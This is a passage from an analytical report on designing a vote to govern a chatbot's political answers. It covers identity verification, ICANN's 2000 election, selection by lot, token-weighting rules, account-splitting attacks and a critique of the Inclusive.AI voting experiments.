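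Regulators have widened the gaps. Kenya was the first country to suspend the project, within days of its launch (Meyer, 2023, *Kenya becomes the first country to suspend Sam Altman’s Worldcoin A.I.-crypto scheme*). Several later orders were issued because World gave people cryptocurrency in return for a scan. The Philippine privacy commission cited "undue influence" on consent in its stop order (BusinessWorld, *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*). Thailand objected to the exchange of scans for payment and ordered the company to delete 1.2 million scans (Smalley, 2025, *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*). Colombia made its closure order final in June 2026, and its regulator held that consent to biometric processing "cannot be conditioned on economic incentives" (Moss, 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*).

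In Europe the complaints were different. Spain suspended the project in March 2024, partly because it had collected data from minors and did not let people withdraw their consent. The Spanish National Court upheld the suspension, according to the law firm Letslaw. Portugal also acted on complaints about minors, but World later resumed there, according to DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations*. The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), reprimanded the project for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It also ordered the project to erase codes collected up to December 2024 once the decision becomes final. World has appealed, and says it deleted the plain-text codes when it switched to a system in which several parties compare codes jointly.

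The Bavarian order covers the codes that World uses to recognise someone who registers a second time. If World erases a person's code but leaves the identity active, that person can enrol again and vote twice. If it also cancels the identity, the person cannot vote until they are scanned again, which may be illegal in their country. Encrypting or splitting up the codes may not solve this problem. Colombia's regulator said that neither step makes biometric data anonymous while the system can still single out an individual, which a duplicate check must do.

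Even a perfect scan would show only that a real person enrolled at the Orb, and somebody else may hold the phone when the vote takes place. Police in Singapore have investigated suspected unlicensed buying and selling of Worldcoin accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore. The foundation could require a fresh face check for each vote, which would make rented identities less convenient to use, but a buyer could still pay the real owner to cast the vote.

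### A global ballot in 2000

The closest precedent for a worldwide vote on a technical system is the October 2000 election at ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Internet users elected five of the nineteen members of its board. Anyone aged 16 or over with an email address and a postal address could register. ICANN posted each applicant a code to enter online to activate their membership. This made fake voters slower and more expensive to create, but it did not stop one person from registering at several addresses.

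Demand overwhelmed the registration system, and many people could not get through. About 158,600 registered, 76,183 activated their membership and 34,035 voted. That is 45 per cent of the activated members, but only 21 per cent of those who registered. Each of five regions filled one seat:

| Region | Votes cast | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 17,745 | 52% |
| Europe | 11,309 | 33% |
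| North America | 3,449 | 10% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1,402 | 4% |
| Africa | 130 | 0.4% |

These numbers reflect the recruiting campaigns more than the number of internet users. North America had far more people online than its 3,449 votes suggest. In Japan, companies and trade bodies urged people to sign up, and in Germany the news site Spiegel Online campaigned for registration. German voters helped elect Andy Müller-Maguhn, a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association. Regional seats kept Asia and Europe from taking the whole board, but they also made one African vote count as much as 136 Asian ones.

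ICANN never repeated the election. In 2001 a study committee under the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt proposed a holders' electorate, restricting the vote to people who owned domain names, partly because registration records would make voters easier to verify. ICANN instead adopted new bylaws, effective December 2002, under which a nominating committee chose the directors, and the committee's first picks replaced the elected directors in mid-2003. A foundation that opens registration to the world should expect the same pattern as in ICANN's election, with the most successful sign-up drives determining who makes up the electorate.

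### Selection by lot

Choosing participants by lot removes the advantage of sign-up drives, because nobody can put themselves forward. Ford counts citizens' assemblies among the most promising democratic innovations because their members, a varied group of ordinary people, hear views from outside their own circles and examine the evidence together before deciding a question. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a chair, and its recommendation on abortion led to the referendum that changed the constitution. In at least one large trial for AI, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023 to discuss how chatbots should behave. The results were advice that Meta did not have to follow.

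The foundation could run a draw among its users in this way:

1. It lists all accounts that existed before it announced the vote, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
2. It names a future moment at which a public source will produce a random number.
3. It uses that number to pick accounts from the list, so that an auditor with access to the list can repeat the draw.
4. It invites the people it has picked, checks their identity by video call and pays them for their time.
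5. From those who accept, it draws a panel that matches the users by age, sex and country.

Fake accounts still matter, but much less. An attacker who adds 50,000 accounts to the 5 million holds about 1 per cent of the entries and can expect about 10 places in a panel of 1,000. Filling those places takes 10 different people who can pass a video call. It is also affordable to check 1,000 people carefully, but not to scan 5 million.

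Selecting participants at random from the affected public requires a different list. Some countries have population registers or address files, but no such list covers the whole world. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change instead selected 100 places at random, weighted by population, and had local organisations recruit candidates in each.

The size of the panel limits how well it can represent the population. With 1,000 members, a simple random sample gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and with 100 members it is about 10. A minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 37 per cent chance of having no member on a panel of 100. Refusals make the panel less representative, because if only 4 per cent of the people invited accept, they are likely to be more interested in politics than the rest. Matching them to the population by age and sex does not correct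 for that.

The larger drawback is that few users take part. On a panel of 1,000, each of the 5 million users has one chance in 5,000 of a seat, and the candidate whom the chatbot slandered has no right to one. Those left out may reasonably feel that nobody asked them. A small panel is also easier to pressure or bribe once its members' names are known. And because members know little about the subject at the start, whoever writes the question and picks the expert witnesses can strongly influence the answer. The foundation should give those tasks to somebody else and let any user submit evidence that the panel has to see.

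## Choose how votes are weighted

On a panel chosen by lot, each member has one vote. If the foundation lets token holders vote instead, it needs a formula that turns the tokens in an account into votes. In the table, t is the number of tokens in an account. The last column compares a holder of one million tokens with the foundation's average holder, who has 5,000.

| Rule | Votes from one account | Purpose | Large holder against average holder |
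|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | t | More say for people with more at stake | 200 to 1 |
| Time lock | t × years locked ÷ 4 | More say for people who can't leave soon | 200 to 1 for equal locks |
| Conviction | t × (1 − 2^(−days of support ÷ half-life)) | Lasting support counts for more than a sudden surge | 200 to 1 for equally long support |
| Reputation | Points earned, whatever t is | More say for people who do useful work | No fixed ratio |
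| Cap | t, up to a limit | Restrain the largest holders | 10 to 1 with a limit of 50,000 |
| Square root | √t | Narrow the gap between large and small holders | 14 to 1 |

### Who bears the cost of a bad decision

Most designers start from one vote per token. *Designing a Token Economy* (Kivilo, Norta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large share of governance protocols use token-based voting. The best-known case against token-based voting is a 2021 essay by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, who calls it "coin voting". The essay is in his collection *Proof of Stake* (2022).

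The essay fairly states the usual defence, that holders who vote badly lose their own money. A contributor to *Limit voting power of whales*, a thread on the Bancor trading protocol's forum, thought this gave even small holders enough reason to vote, since a well-run protocol should earn more for every holder.

Buterin replies that holders bear the cost collectively, while each of them decides alone. Let D be one holder's loss from a bad decision, p the chance that this holder's vote settles the result, and B a bribe. The holder comes out ahead by taking the bribe whenever

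B > D × p

Suppose a proposal would cut the price of the foundation's token by 20 per cent, and the average holder would lose $1,000. If that holder has a one in 1,000 chance of settling the vote, supporting the proposal has an expected cost of $1, so a $2 bribe more than covers it. If 1,200 average holders cast the 6 million tokens in a typical vote, an attacker could buy a majority of those votes for about $1,200, even though the proposal would cost all holders together $20 million.

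Many real holders would refuse an open bribe, but they can still give up their votes by lending their tokens or leaving them with an exchange. An attacker can deposit ether with a lending service, borrow the project's tokens, vote with them and return them. If the tokens' price falls in the meantime, the lender takes the loss. Exchanges can also vote with the tokens they hold for customers, and Buterin says there is evidence that some have.

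DAOs have seen far less bribery than this arithmetic implies. Buterin attributes this to close-knit communities, tokens concentrated among a few large holders who know one another, and immature markets for borrowing votes. Someone with 10 per cent of the supply bears 10 per cent of any loss and often settles the vote, so the defence of token voting applies quite well to that person. This is awkward for reformers, because a rule that spreads votes more widely also gives them to people who are cheaper to bribe.

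Some of Buterin's complaints apply even without an attacker. Small holders have little reason to study a proposal whose outcome they can't change, so large holders tend to get their way. Large holders may also own stakes in competing or connected projects. And holders as a group overvalue a rising token price, even when it comes at users' expense. This last complaint is the most serious for a chatbot whose slanted answers attract paying customers. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reported in January that he still considered the design inefficient and vulnerable to capture.

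One fix is to make supporters of a proposal pay if it goes wrong. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a scheme in which a vote in favour is also a binding offer to buy more tokens at a little below the current price. If supporters had to offer 80 cents and the token then fell to 50, opponents could sell to them at 80. That would discourage people from backing proposals that would crash the token's price, but it would not deter support for a proposal that raises the price and misleads voters.

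### Votes that take time to build

Time locks deal with people who buy tokens, vote and then sell. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes one user who bought a large amount of AAVE, a lending protocol's token, and held it only for the duration of two votes. It also cites a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in 10 of which the attackers bought tokens on the open market and voted with them immediately.

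Under a simple lock, every locked token counts equally and holders must wait before they can withdraw. Curve, a trading protocol, gives more votes for longer locks, up to four years. Someone who locks for one week needs 208 times as many tokens as someone who locks for four years to get the same votes, according to *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (2023). With 5,000 of the foundation's tokens, a member would have 5,000 votes after a four-year lock and 24 after a one-week lock. In most such systems, the votes shrink as the lock nears its end. The Internet Computer, a blockchain that hosts applications, instead uses two multipliers, according to *The Economics of Blockchain Governance* (2024). One rises with the notice a holder must give before withdrawing, and the other with the time the tokens have already been staked.

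Locking tokens partly answers the objection that the average holder can sell within minutes of a bad vote, but it favours people who can spare the money for four years. Holders can also get around the lock by using a contract that locks tokens on their behalf and gives them a claim they can sell at any time, which is why Buterin compares time locks to a newspaper's paywall.

Conviction voting gives members' tokens more weight the longer they back a proposal. The proposal passes once its accumulated support, or conviction, crosses a threshold. 1Hive, which funds projects from a common pool, was the first community to use it in production. Gitcoin's *Conviction voting* gives the default half-life in 1Hive's software as 48 hours, so a member's tokens reach half their full weight after two days, three quarters after four and 94 per cent after eight. Tokens bought a few hours before a decision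 therefore have almost no effect.

The threshold rises with the share of the fund that a proposal requests. *The Trigger Function*, a technical note on the method, compares the equation to the repulsion between electrons, because the threshold shoots up near a ceiling. For support that has had time to mature, the rule comes down to

share of tokens needed = ρ ÷ (β − z)²

where z is the share of the fund requested, β is the ceiling and ρ sets the general level of difficulty. Say the foundation chose a β of 20 per cent and a ρ of 0.0025 for its $20 million treasury. A $50,000 grant would need the support of 6.4 per cent of tokens, a $1 million grant 11 per cent and a $2 million grant 25 per cent. A request for $3 million would need every token.

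Conviction voting works well for handing out grants but poorly for deciding what the chatbot says about elections, because that proposal requests no money and the basic scheme doesn't let people vote against a proposal. *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) adds that conviction voting still favours the wealthy, and that people who change their minds may keep backing the wrong option because they would lose the weight they have built up if they switched.

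Bittensor, the AI network, has adapted conviction to decide who owns a subnet. Under the old rules, Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains, an owner could stop managing a subnet and go on collecting 18 per cent of its newly issued tokens. Now anyone can lock a subnet's tokens behind a candidate. The growth table in Taostats' *Conviction* fits the formula

conviction = tokens locked × (1 − e^(−days ÷ 79.3))

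which gives 32 per cent of full weight after 30 days, 68 per cent after 90 and 99 per cent after a year. Once a subnet is a year old and its total conviction reaches 10 per cent of its outstanding tokens, the candidate with the most conviction takes it over. Bittensor's *Conviction locks* describes the transfer as automatic.

The sitting owner's tokens count in full at once. Against an owner with 10,000 locked tokens, a challenger who locks 12,000 needs about 142 days to pull ahead, and one who locks 20,000 needs 55. A challenger with more money can therefore shorten the wait considerably by locking more tokens. In practice both would need longer, because the owner's share of new tokens locks automatically and keeps raising the amount they have to beat. When conviction went live in May 2026, it was only a signal, and TAO Daily's *Conviction Is Live* noted that the takeover mechanism was not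 yet switched on.

Reputation weighting counts points instead of tokens. Members can't transfer these points, which they earn for work such as fixing code or, at the foundation, finding election questions that the chatbot gets wrong. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (Axelsen, Jensen and Ross, 2022) includes reputation and token-weighted voting among its five dimensions for judging whether a DAO is decentralised.

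The hard part is deciding what counts as useful work. Buterin suggests starting with 10 to 100 hand-picked contributors and letting the participants in each round set the criteria for the next, so the founders' tastes could persist for a long time. He also suggests giving members more points when their past decisions turn out well. That might work for a treasury, where members can check what a grant achieved, but they would disagree about whether decisions on political answers had turned out well.

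### Two schemes called quadratic voting

The name "quadratic voting" is used for two different schemes. In the original, people pay for votes, and the price is the square of the number they buy. In many DAOs, voters pay nothing and the software replaces each token balance with its square root, so the theory behind the original scheme does not apply.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, model a group of N people choosing between two options. Each person puts a private value u on getting the preferred one. A person who buys v votes pays v² dollars, so the price of a little more voting power rises in step with 2v. People keep buying until that price equals what the extra power is worth to them, which is u multiplied by its effect on the result. If everyone expects the same effect per vote, each person buys

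v = p × u

where p is the same for everyone. The vote total is then p times the sum of all the values, and the side with more total value wins. Only a quadratic price does this, because only a quadratic cost has a marginal cost that rises in a straight line.

Suppose one supporter values a change at $100 and three opponents each value stopping it at $20. Each person values an extra vote at a tenth of that amount, which is $10 for the supporter and $2 for each opponent. If the price of a person's votes in dollars is the square of the number bought, the supporter buys 5 votes for $25, each opponent buys 1 vote for $1, and the change passes by 5 to 3. A ballot with one vote per person would have rejected it by 3 to 1, although the supporter's $100 exceeds the opponents' combined $60. At a flat price of $5 a vote, the opponents would buy nothing and the supporter would have reason to keep buying.

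The full proof is more complicated than this sketch because people do not all have the same effect on the result, and Lalley and Weyl show that the differences can be large. When one side is ahead on average, most people buy on the order of 1/N votes each, so the total stays about the same however many take part. Somebody on the losing side with an extreme enough stake could then afford to overturn the result alone. But the chance of having such a person in the group also shrinks like 1/N, and the expected loss of value falls towards zero as the group grows.

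That result rests on several assumptions, and square-root weighting breaks at least three of them.

The model assumes that voters spend their tokens. If the software only reads a holder's balance, the holder gives up nothing by voting and has no reason to hold back on questions that don't matter to them. Someone with 10,000 tokens and no interest in elections casts 100 votes on the chatbot's political answers, while someone with 100 tokens who cares intensely casts 10. The votes measure wealth on a compressed scale and don't measure how strongly people feel. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, call the two schemes equivalent because w tokens give √w votes in both, but this holds only if the voter spends the tokens. A common compromise gives each person a budget of credits to spend across several questions. Using credits on one question leaves fewer for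 the rest, so voters again have a reason to hold back on questions that matter less to them.

The model also assumes that each voter is one person with one account, which a blockchain can't check.

The final assumption is that voters' values are independent of one another. But token holders all own the same asset and react to the same price, so their preferences tend to move together, and groups of them can coordinate.

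Even where all the assumptions hold, the scheme is "efficient" only in the sense that it maximises total willingness to pay, and a rich user can pay more than a poor one who cares just as much. Lalley and Weyl acknowledge that other goals are possible and that many involve distribution.

### What splitting does to the square root

Suppose a holder divides t tokens evenly among k accounts. Each account has t/k tokens and casts √(t/k) votes, so together they cast

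k × √(t/k) = √(kt)

A holder gets the most votes by splitting tokens evenly across accounts, because a token adds more votes to a small account than to a large one. With 10,000 tokens, the holder gets 100 votes from one account, 1,000 from 100 accounts and 10,000 from 10,000 accounts, which is one vote per token again. If accounts can hold fractions of a token, the holder can split further and get more votes than tokens.

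The original scheme has the same weakness. Five votes cost $25 through one account, but only $5 through five accounts with one vote each.

Fees put a limit on this. If each account costs c tokens to open and vote with, k accounts cast

√(k × (t − ck))

votes. Here is the result for 10,000 tokens.

| Accounts | Votes with no fee | Votes with a fee of 1 token per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
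| 100 | 1,000 | 995 |
| 5,000 | 7,071 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

A holder with t tokens who pays a fee of c tokens per account gets the most votes by opening t/(2c) accounts. Half the tokens go on fees, each account holds c tokens, and the holder has t/(2√c) votes in total. The fee makes votes more expensive, but because c is fixed, the number of votes is still proportional to wealth.

A holder gets more votes from two accounts than from one whenever t is more than 3c. The foundation would therefore have to charge at least $3,333 per account, two thirds of what its average holder owns, to stop a holder of 10,000 tokens from splitting them. A $1 fee would barely deter splitting, because the same holder could spend $100 on 100 accounts, keep the other 9,900 tokens, and get almost ten times as many votes.

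Caps fail for the same reason. If the limit is 50,000 votes per account, a holder of a million tokens can avoid it by splitting them across 20 accounts. A participant in the Bancor thread pointed out that voting there was free, so evading a cap incurred only the fees for building up another address.

### Fifty real votes, recounted

Bennett and colleagues at Circle Research generalise the argument to every rule that depends only on an account's balance. If an account with some balance m earns any votes, a holder can split their tokens into as many accounts of that size as possible. Their total votes then grow at least in proportion to their tokens, whatever the shape of the curve. A fixed fee per account makes each copy more expensive but doesn't prevent this growth.

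They then tested how much this would matter in practice. They took the ten most recent finished proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five DAOs: ENS, which registers names for Ethereum accounts; the lending protocol Compound; the exchange Uniswap; and Arbitrum and ZKsync, two networks built on top of Ethereum. For each proposal, they recounted the votes under four rules and calculated how much an attacker would need to spend to match everyone who had voted, using token prices and network fees from around the date of the proposal. These are the averages.

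| DAO | One vote per token | Square root | Logarithm | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | $3,300 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | $2,400 | $97 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | $1,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | $4,300 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | $4,900 | $1,300 |

Weighting each account's vote by the square root of its token balance cuts the cost of an attack by a factor of between 1,172 and 4,039, and rules that flatten large balances even more are generally even cheaper to attack. Honest large holders lose most of their votes because they keep their tokens in one account, while an attacker avoids that loss by splitting tokens across many accounts.

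With all $74,900 in a single account, the Uniswap attacker would have only 1/259 of the votes needed. Because votes grow with the square root of the tokens held, getting enough votes from one account would take about 67,000 times as much money, or roughly $5 billion, which is more than sixteen times the cost under one vote per token. The rule therefore protects very well against a rich attacker with one identity but hardly at all against an attacker with thousands of accounts.

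The dollar figures assume that honest voters don't split their tokens. If splitting is worthwhile, large honest holders can do it too, and an attacker would then have to come much closer to matching their full holdings. Bennett and colleagues also concede that a visible attack might bring out more voters. But other features of the model overstate the cost. By the formula, about half of the $74,900 is spent on tokens, which the attacker can sell again. If the DAO voted off-chain, where casting a vote is free, the cost would fall by roughly another half. Doubling the fees would raise it by only 41 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is so wide that no plausible correction would make a square-root rule secure without an identity check.

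The paper considers several remedies. Deposits, longer holding periods and conviction-style delays make an attack more expensive or slower to prepare, but an attacker can set up the accounts months ahead. Fees that rise with each additional account would work if the system could identify accounts with the same owner, but it can't. Proof of personhood makes this possible, but only as long as buying or faking credentials costs more than the attack would bring in.

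The remaining proposals combine rules. A DAO could require a majority in two counts, one weighted by the square root of each account's tokens and one by the tokens themselves, so that an attacker who wins the first by splitting tokens across accounts still has to buy a majority in the second. This protects a treasury well, but it also gives a veto to the large holders whose power the square root was supposed to reduce. A DAO could also require yes votes from a minimum number of verified people. The minimum has to be high, since 500 rented identities at $50 each would cost an attacker only $25,000.

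### What each rule needs from the identity system

Time locks and conviction voting count tokens in proportion, as one vote per token does, so holders gain nothing by splitting their tokens among several accounts under any of these rules. This is an advantage for spending decisions, where a lock can also keep out people who buy tokens for a single vote.

A reputation system has to make sure that the person using an account is the one who earned its points, because members can sell an account by handing over its key. If the system awards points just for attending, it also has to stop one person from attending under several accounts.

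Caps, square-root weighting and ballots all need one account per person, but a failure of that check does much more damage under some of them than others. In a ballot, an extra identity adds one vote. Under square-root weighting, it adds more votes for people who have more tokens. A holder of a million tokens has 1,000 votes with one identity and 1,414 after splitting the tokens equally between two, a gain equal to the votes of almost six average holders. To gain as much with one identity, that holder would have to buy another million tokens for $1 million, so a rich attacker could pay a stranger a large sum to use their identity. An identity system that can withstand such offers is more than strong enough for a ballot, which would also let the foundation include users who own no tokens.

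## Test the voting rule on people first: the Inclusive.AI experiment

A designer can use a formula to work out what a calculating voter would gain by splitting tokens, but not whether ordinary users will understand a rule or accept a result they dislike. The foundation could learn this by trying several rules on small groups before adopting one. Inclusive.AI, a platform that university researchers built with a grant from OpenAI, is the closest thing to such a trial so far. The team ran two experiments on it. The later one dealt with how an AI model should handle political material, which is nearly the same subject as the foundation's vote.

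### From a debate clip to a ballot

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI with Public Values*, recruited 114 US adults who already used generative AI and paid them $30 each. Participants began with GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Ten journalists and media scholars had helped choose the clip, and they found the description accurate but flat because it left out the conflict and the personal attacks.

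Each participant discussed the description with a chatbot and then with other participants in a group chat. They then voted on what the developer should do next: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a feedback loop for users, or analyse the speakers' emotions. The researchers had drawn up these options from pilot studies, so participants could not add their own.

The software assigned people at random to one of two voting methods. In weighted voting, people split their tokens among the options and each token counts as one vote. In quadratic voting, an option gets votes equal to the square root of the tokens a person puts on it. The paper's tables label the weighted method "ranked", but participants did not put the options in order. Snapshot, the platform that collected the votes, lists ranked-choice voting as a separate type in its guide *Voting types*.

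Within each method, some people voted in a group where everyone had the same number of tokens. The rest voted in a group where 20 per cent of the people, called early adopters, got 80 per cent of the tokens. In a group of 30, each of the six early adopters would have 16 times as many tokens as each of the other 24 people.

Participants could use their tokens only on this one question, so they gave up nothing by voting. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a square-root count, and it provides little evidence about whether quadratic voting measures how strongly they feel.

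### The same order under every rule

The table shows the average share of tokens that people in each group put on each option.

| Condition | People | Keep current model | More specific facts | Feedback loop | Analyse emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 29 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 tokens | 30 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Weighted, equal tokens | 27 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
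| Weighted, 20/80 tokens | 28 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The four options came in the same order by average share in all four groups, with "More specific facts" first. Each group's shares add up to between 0.92 and 1.00. The paper does not explain why some totals fall below 1.00, but unspent tokens could account for it.

These are averages of how each person split their tokens, so an early adopter counts no more than anyone else. A final tally could be very different. Suppose a group of 30 has 600 tokens, and six early adopters hold 80 each while the other 24 people hold 5 each. If the early adopters put all their tokens on emotions and everyone else puts all theirs on facts, the average shares are 0.80 for facts and 0.20 for emotions. In a weighted tally, emotions wins by 480 votes to 120. In a quadratic tally, the two options tie at about 54 votes each.

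Sharma and colleagues nevertheless use the averages to argue that early adopters influenced the outcome, because the gap between emotions and the feedback loop was narrower in the groups with unequal tokens. The gap was 0.09 with unequal tokens and 0.11 with equal tokens under quadratic voting, and 0.05 and 0.10 under weighted voting. But early adopters were only a fifth of the people in these averages, and the differences are too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

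The paper's abstract also states that voting methods "significantly influence outcomes", but the table gives little support for this. With the two groups using each method combined, "more specific facts" got 38 per cent under quadratic voting and 40 per cent under weighted voting. The largest difference between any two groups on any option is 0.43 against 0.33, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The paper reports no significance test comparing the four groups' allocations. These people probably wanted mostly the same thing whichever way they voted.

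It is less clear what they wanted. In the group chats, some participants called fact-checking crucial. Others didn't want it, and one pointed out that fact-checkers can be biased too. "Provide more specific facts" could mean adding detail about what the candidates said or correcting their false claims. An engineer at the foundation who received this result would still have to choose between the two, which is most of the decision on a political question.

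### How people rated the process

Participants also rated the voting process on a scale from 1 to 5. Quadratic voting averaged 3.89 with equal tokens and 4.17 with unequal tokens, while weighted voting averaged 3.96 with equal tokens and 3.93 with unequal tokens. The highest rating came from a group in which a fifth of the people held most of the tokens.

That doesn't show that people like inequality. The published paper presents these four numbers as general views of the process, but an earlier version, *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), gives them as answers to one question about maintaining order. The differences are also small. Answers to a similar question in the team's earlier experiment had a standard deviation of 1 point. If answers varied as much here, the 0.28-point gap between the highest and lowest groups would be only about one standard error.

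An average rating can also hide a split between large and small holders. If all six early adopters in the top-rated group had rated the process 5, the other 24 people would have averaged 3.96, the same as the group that used weighted voting with equal tokens.

The regressions, which estimate how much each feature of the vote shifted people's answers, showed clearer effects. People's agreement that the distribution of voting power "would not result in unexpected outcome" was 0.48 points higher under quadratic voting (P = 0.013) and 0.40 points higher with equal tokens (P = 0.038). P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

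The two features also interacted, with the benefit of quadratic voting 1.15 points larger when tokens were equal than when they were unequal (P = 0.002). Since the four groups were nearly the same size, these figures imply that quadratic voting raised agreement by about 1.1 points with equal tokens and lowered it by about 0.1 with unequal ones. Designers usually choose quadratic voting to limit the influence of large token holders, but in this experiment it raised agreement only when there were no large holders. Some participants, such as one who wrote "the square thing I like", may have been responding more to the explanation of the rule than to its effect.

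Equal tokens had the strongest effect on political equality, raising that score by 0.81 points (P < 0.001), or 0.75 points (P = 0.019) in a model that allows for the interaction. According to the paper's abstract, quadratic voting improved perceptions of political equality, but the figures for it appear only in the earlier version, where it raised the score for political equality by 0.49 points (P = 0.037) and the score for liberal democracy by 0.25 (P = 0.036).

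The survey had nine questions about the vote and ten measures of democracy, and the researchers looked for effects of the voting method, the token split and their combination. With that many possible tests, two or three would fall below P = 0.05 by chance even if nothing had an effect. The effect of equal tokens on political equality is strong enough to take seriously, but the effects of quadratic voting on its own are weak and need a second trial.

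### Who took part, and what the vote left out

Of the participants, 51 per cent were Democrats, 22 per cent were Republicans, and none was 55 or older. Party may have mattered, because Republicans put less weight than Democrats on "more specific facts" (P = 0.084) and more on the feedback loop (P = 0.054). Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard, and there were only about 25 Republicans, but a sample with more of them might have given "more specific facts" a narrower lead.

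The study also excluded everyone who didn't use generative AI, and the first task was a conversation with a chatbot. Discussing the team's earlier experiment, Moats and Ganguly (2024) ask in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* how an AI moderator can include people who are sceptical of AI, and suggest that such people may need a human one. Those sceptics are an important part of the public for a vote on how a chatbot talks about elections.

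Participants did not know which of the four conditions they were in. This kept them from favouring the rule they thought the researchers preferred, but each person also judged one rule without seeing the others. A person with few tokens may not have realised how many the early adopters had. The vote did not change any model, so participants rated a decision without experiencing its consequences.

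The experiment can't support the paper's boldest claim, that quadratic voting let marginalised people influence design decisions "significantly more than under a traditional one-person-one-vote system". The claim may be true, but the experiment didn't include a one-person-one-vote system for comparison. The nearest condition was weighted voting with equal tokens, which ranked the options in the same order as quadratic voting. The paper also doesn't report separately how marginalised participants voted.

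### The earlier vote on image stereotypes

The team had already tried the same four conditions on a different question. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues showed people a picture that the image generator DALL-E had made for the prompt "A nurse is helping a CEO", and asked how such a model should deal with stereotypes. The 183 participants included people with visual impairments and people from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The project's University of Illinois web page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives the number of participants as 235. The researchers wanted to reach underserved groups, but 73 per cent of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and 52 per cent used an AI assistant almost every day.

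Among the 102 people in the first round, "Track and apply user preferences" received the largest average share of tokens in all four conditions, between 0.30 and 0.34. According to the abstract, different voting arrangements produced different winners. These results can both be true because a tally can differ from the averages.

The methods differed noticeably on one option, "use additional user information", where people put about 15 per cent of their tokens under quadratic voting and about 27 per cent under weighted voting. A test across all four options found an association between voting method and allocation (P = 0.022), but it disappeared when the researchers allowed for an interaction with the token split.

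Even that difference may not come from the voting method. Each condition had its own discussion forum. If someone in one forum made a persuasive case against sharing personal data, that whole group might have avoided the option, and the change would appear in the regression as an effect of the voting rule.

Here is how the results compare on three perceptions that both experiments measured. Positive numbers mean a more favourable view.

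| Perception | Feature of the vote | Image experiment | Debate experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Quadratic voting | −0.21 (P = 0.059) | +0.25 (P = 0.036) |
| Political equality | Quadratic voting | +0.26 (P = 0.068) | +0.49 (P = 0.037) |
| No unexpected outcomes from the split of power | Equal tokens | +0.97 (P < 0.001) | +0.40 (P = 0.038) |

The effect of quadratic voting on liberal democracy reversed between the two experiments. On keeping order, quadratic voting with equal tokens scored highest in the image experiment and lowest in the debate experiment. The topics and participants were different, so both results could be real, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. Equal tokens reassured people in both experiments. No independent team appears to have repeated either one. The foundation therefore has some evidence for giving users equal voting power, but very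 little for preferring quadratic voting to a simpler method.

### What perceived fairness can measure

Asking voters whether a rule feels fair is useful because people who consider a vote rigged may ignore the result or stop taking part. Voters also won't trust a rule they can't understand, however sound its mathematics. Their ratings can reveal these problems early and with little effort.

But people can rate a vote highly without knowing whether it works. Participants in the image experiment gave an average of 6.14 out of 7 to the statement that their contributions would be used appropriately in designing the model, although OpenAI hadn't committed to using them. Participants in both experiments also rated qualities that the vote didn't have. Some of the questions came from Varieties of Democracy, a project that assesses how democratic countries are. One of its measures is judicial constraints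 on the executive, which don't exist in a two-day online vote.

Ratings also don't measure security. The researchers recruited each participant through a survey company and issued the tokens themselves, so participants had nothing to gain by opening many accounts. In an open vote, honest users could find a square-root rule just as fair even while an attacker outvoted them by splitting tokens across accounts.

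The most useful ratings of the process would come from people who have just lost the vote. The debate vote stayed open for 48 hours, but the researchers told participants to finish all their tasks within 24 hours of signing in, so many probably rated the process before they knew the result.

### What a better trial would measure

Sharma and colleagues plan to compare their system with moderation by a central authority, voting without discussion, and expert audits. The foundation would also need to compare it with one vote per person, the simplest rule and the one most users already know.

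It would also need far more people. A trial needs about 200 people per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 points, given the variation seen in the image experiment. Adding a one-person-one-vote condition to the team's four would bring the total to 1,000 participants, and paying them at the same rate would take $30,000. Each participant should discuss the question in one of many small groups before the software assigns a voting rule, so that one persuasive speaker can't sway a whole condition.

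The ballot should record each person's single favourite as well as how they split their tokens. The foundation could then recount the same ballots under every rule and see how often the winner changes. If the winner rarely changes, the foundation should choose a rule for its ease of use and resistance to attack. Voters should also work out the result of a small example before they rate a rule, because a high rating from someone who has misunderstood the count is weak evidence for the rule.

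After announcing the result, the foundation should ask people again whether the vote was fair, and report the answers of voters on the losing side and of small token holders separately. It could also pay some participants to try to win by opening extra accounts or buying votes, and record what they spent.

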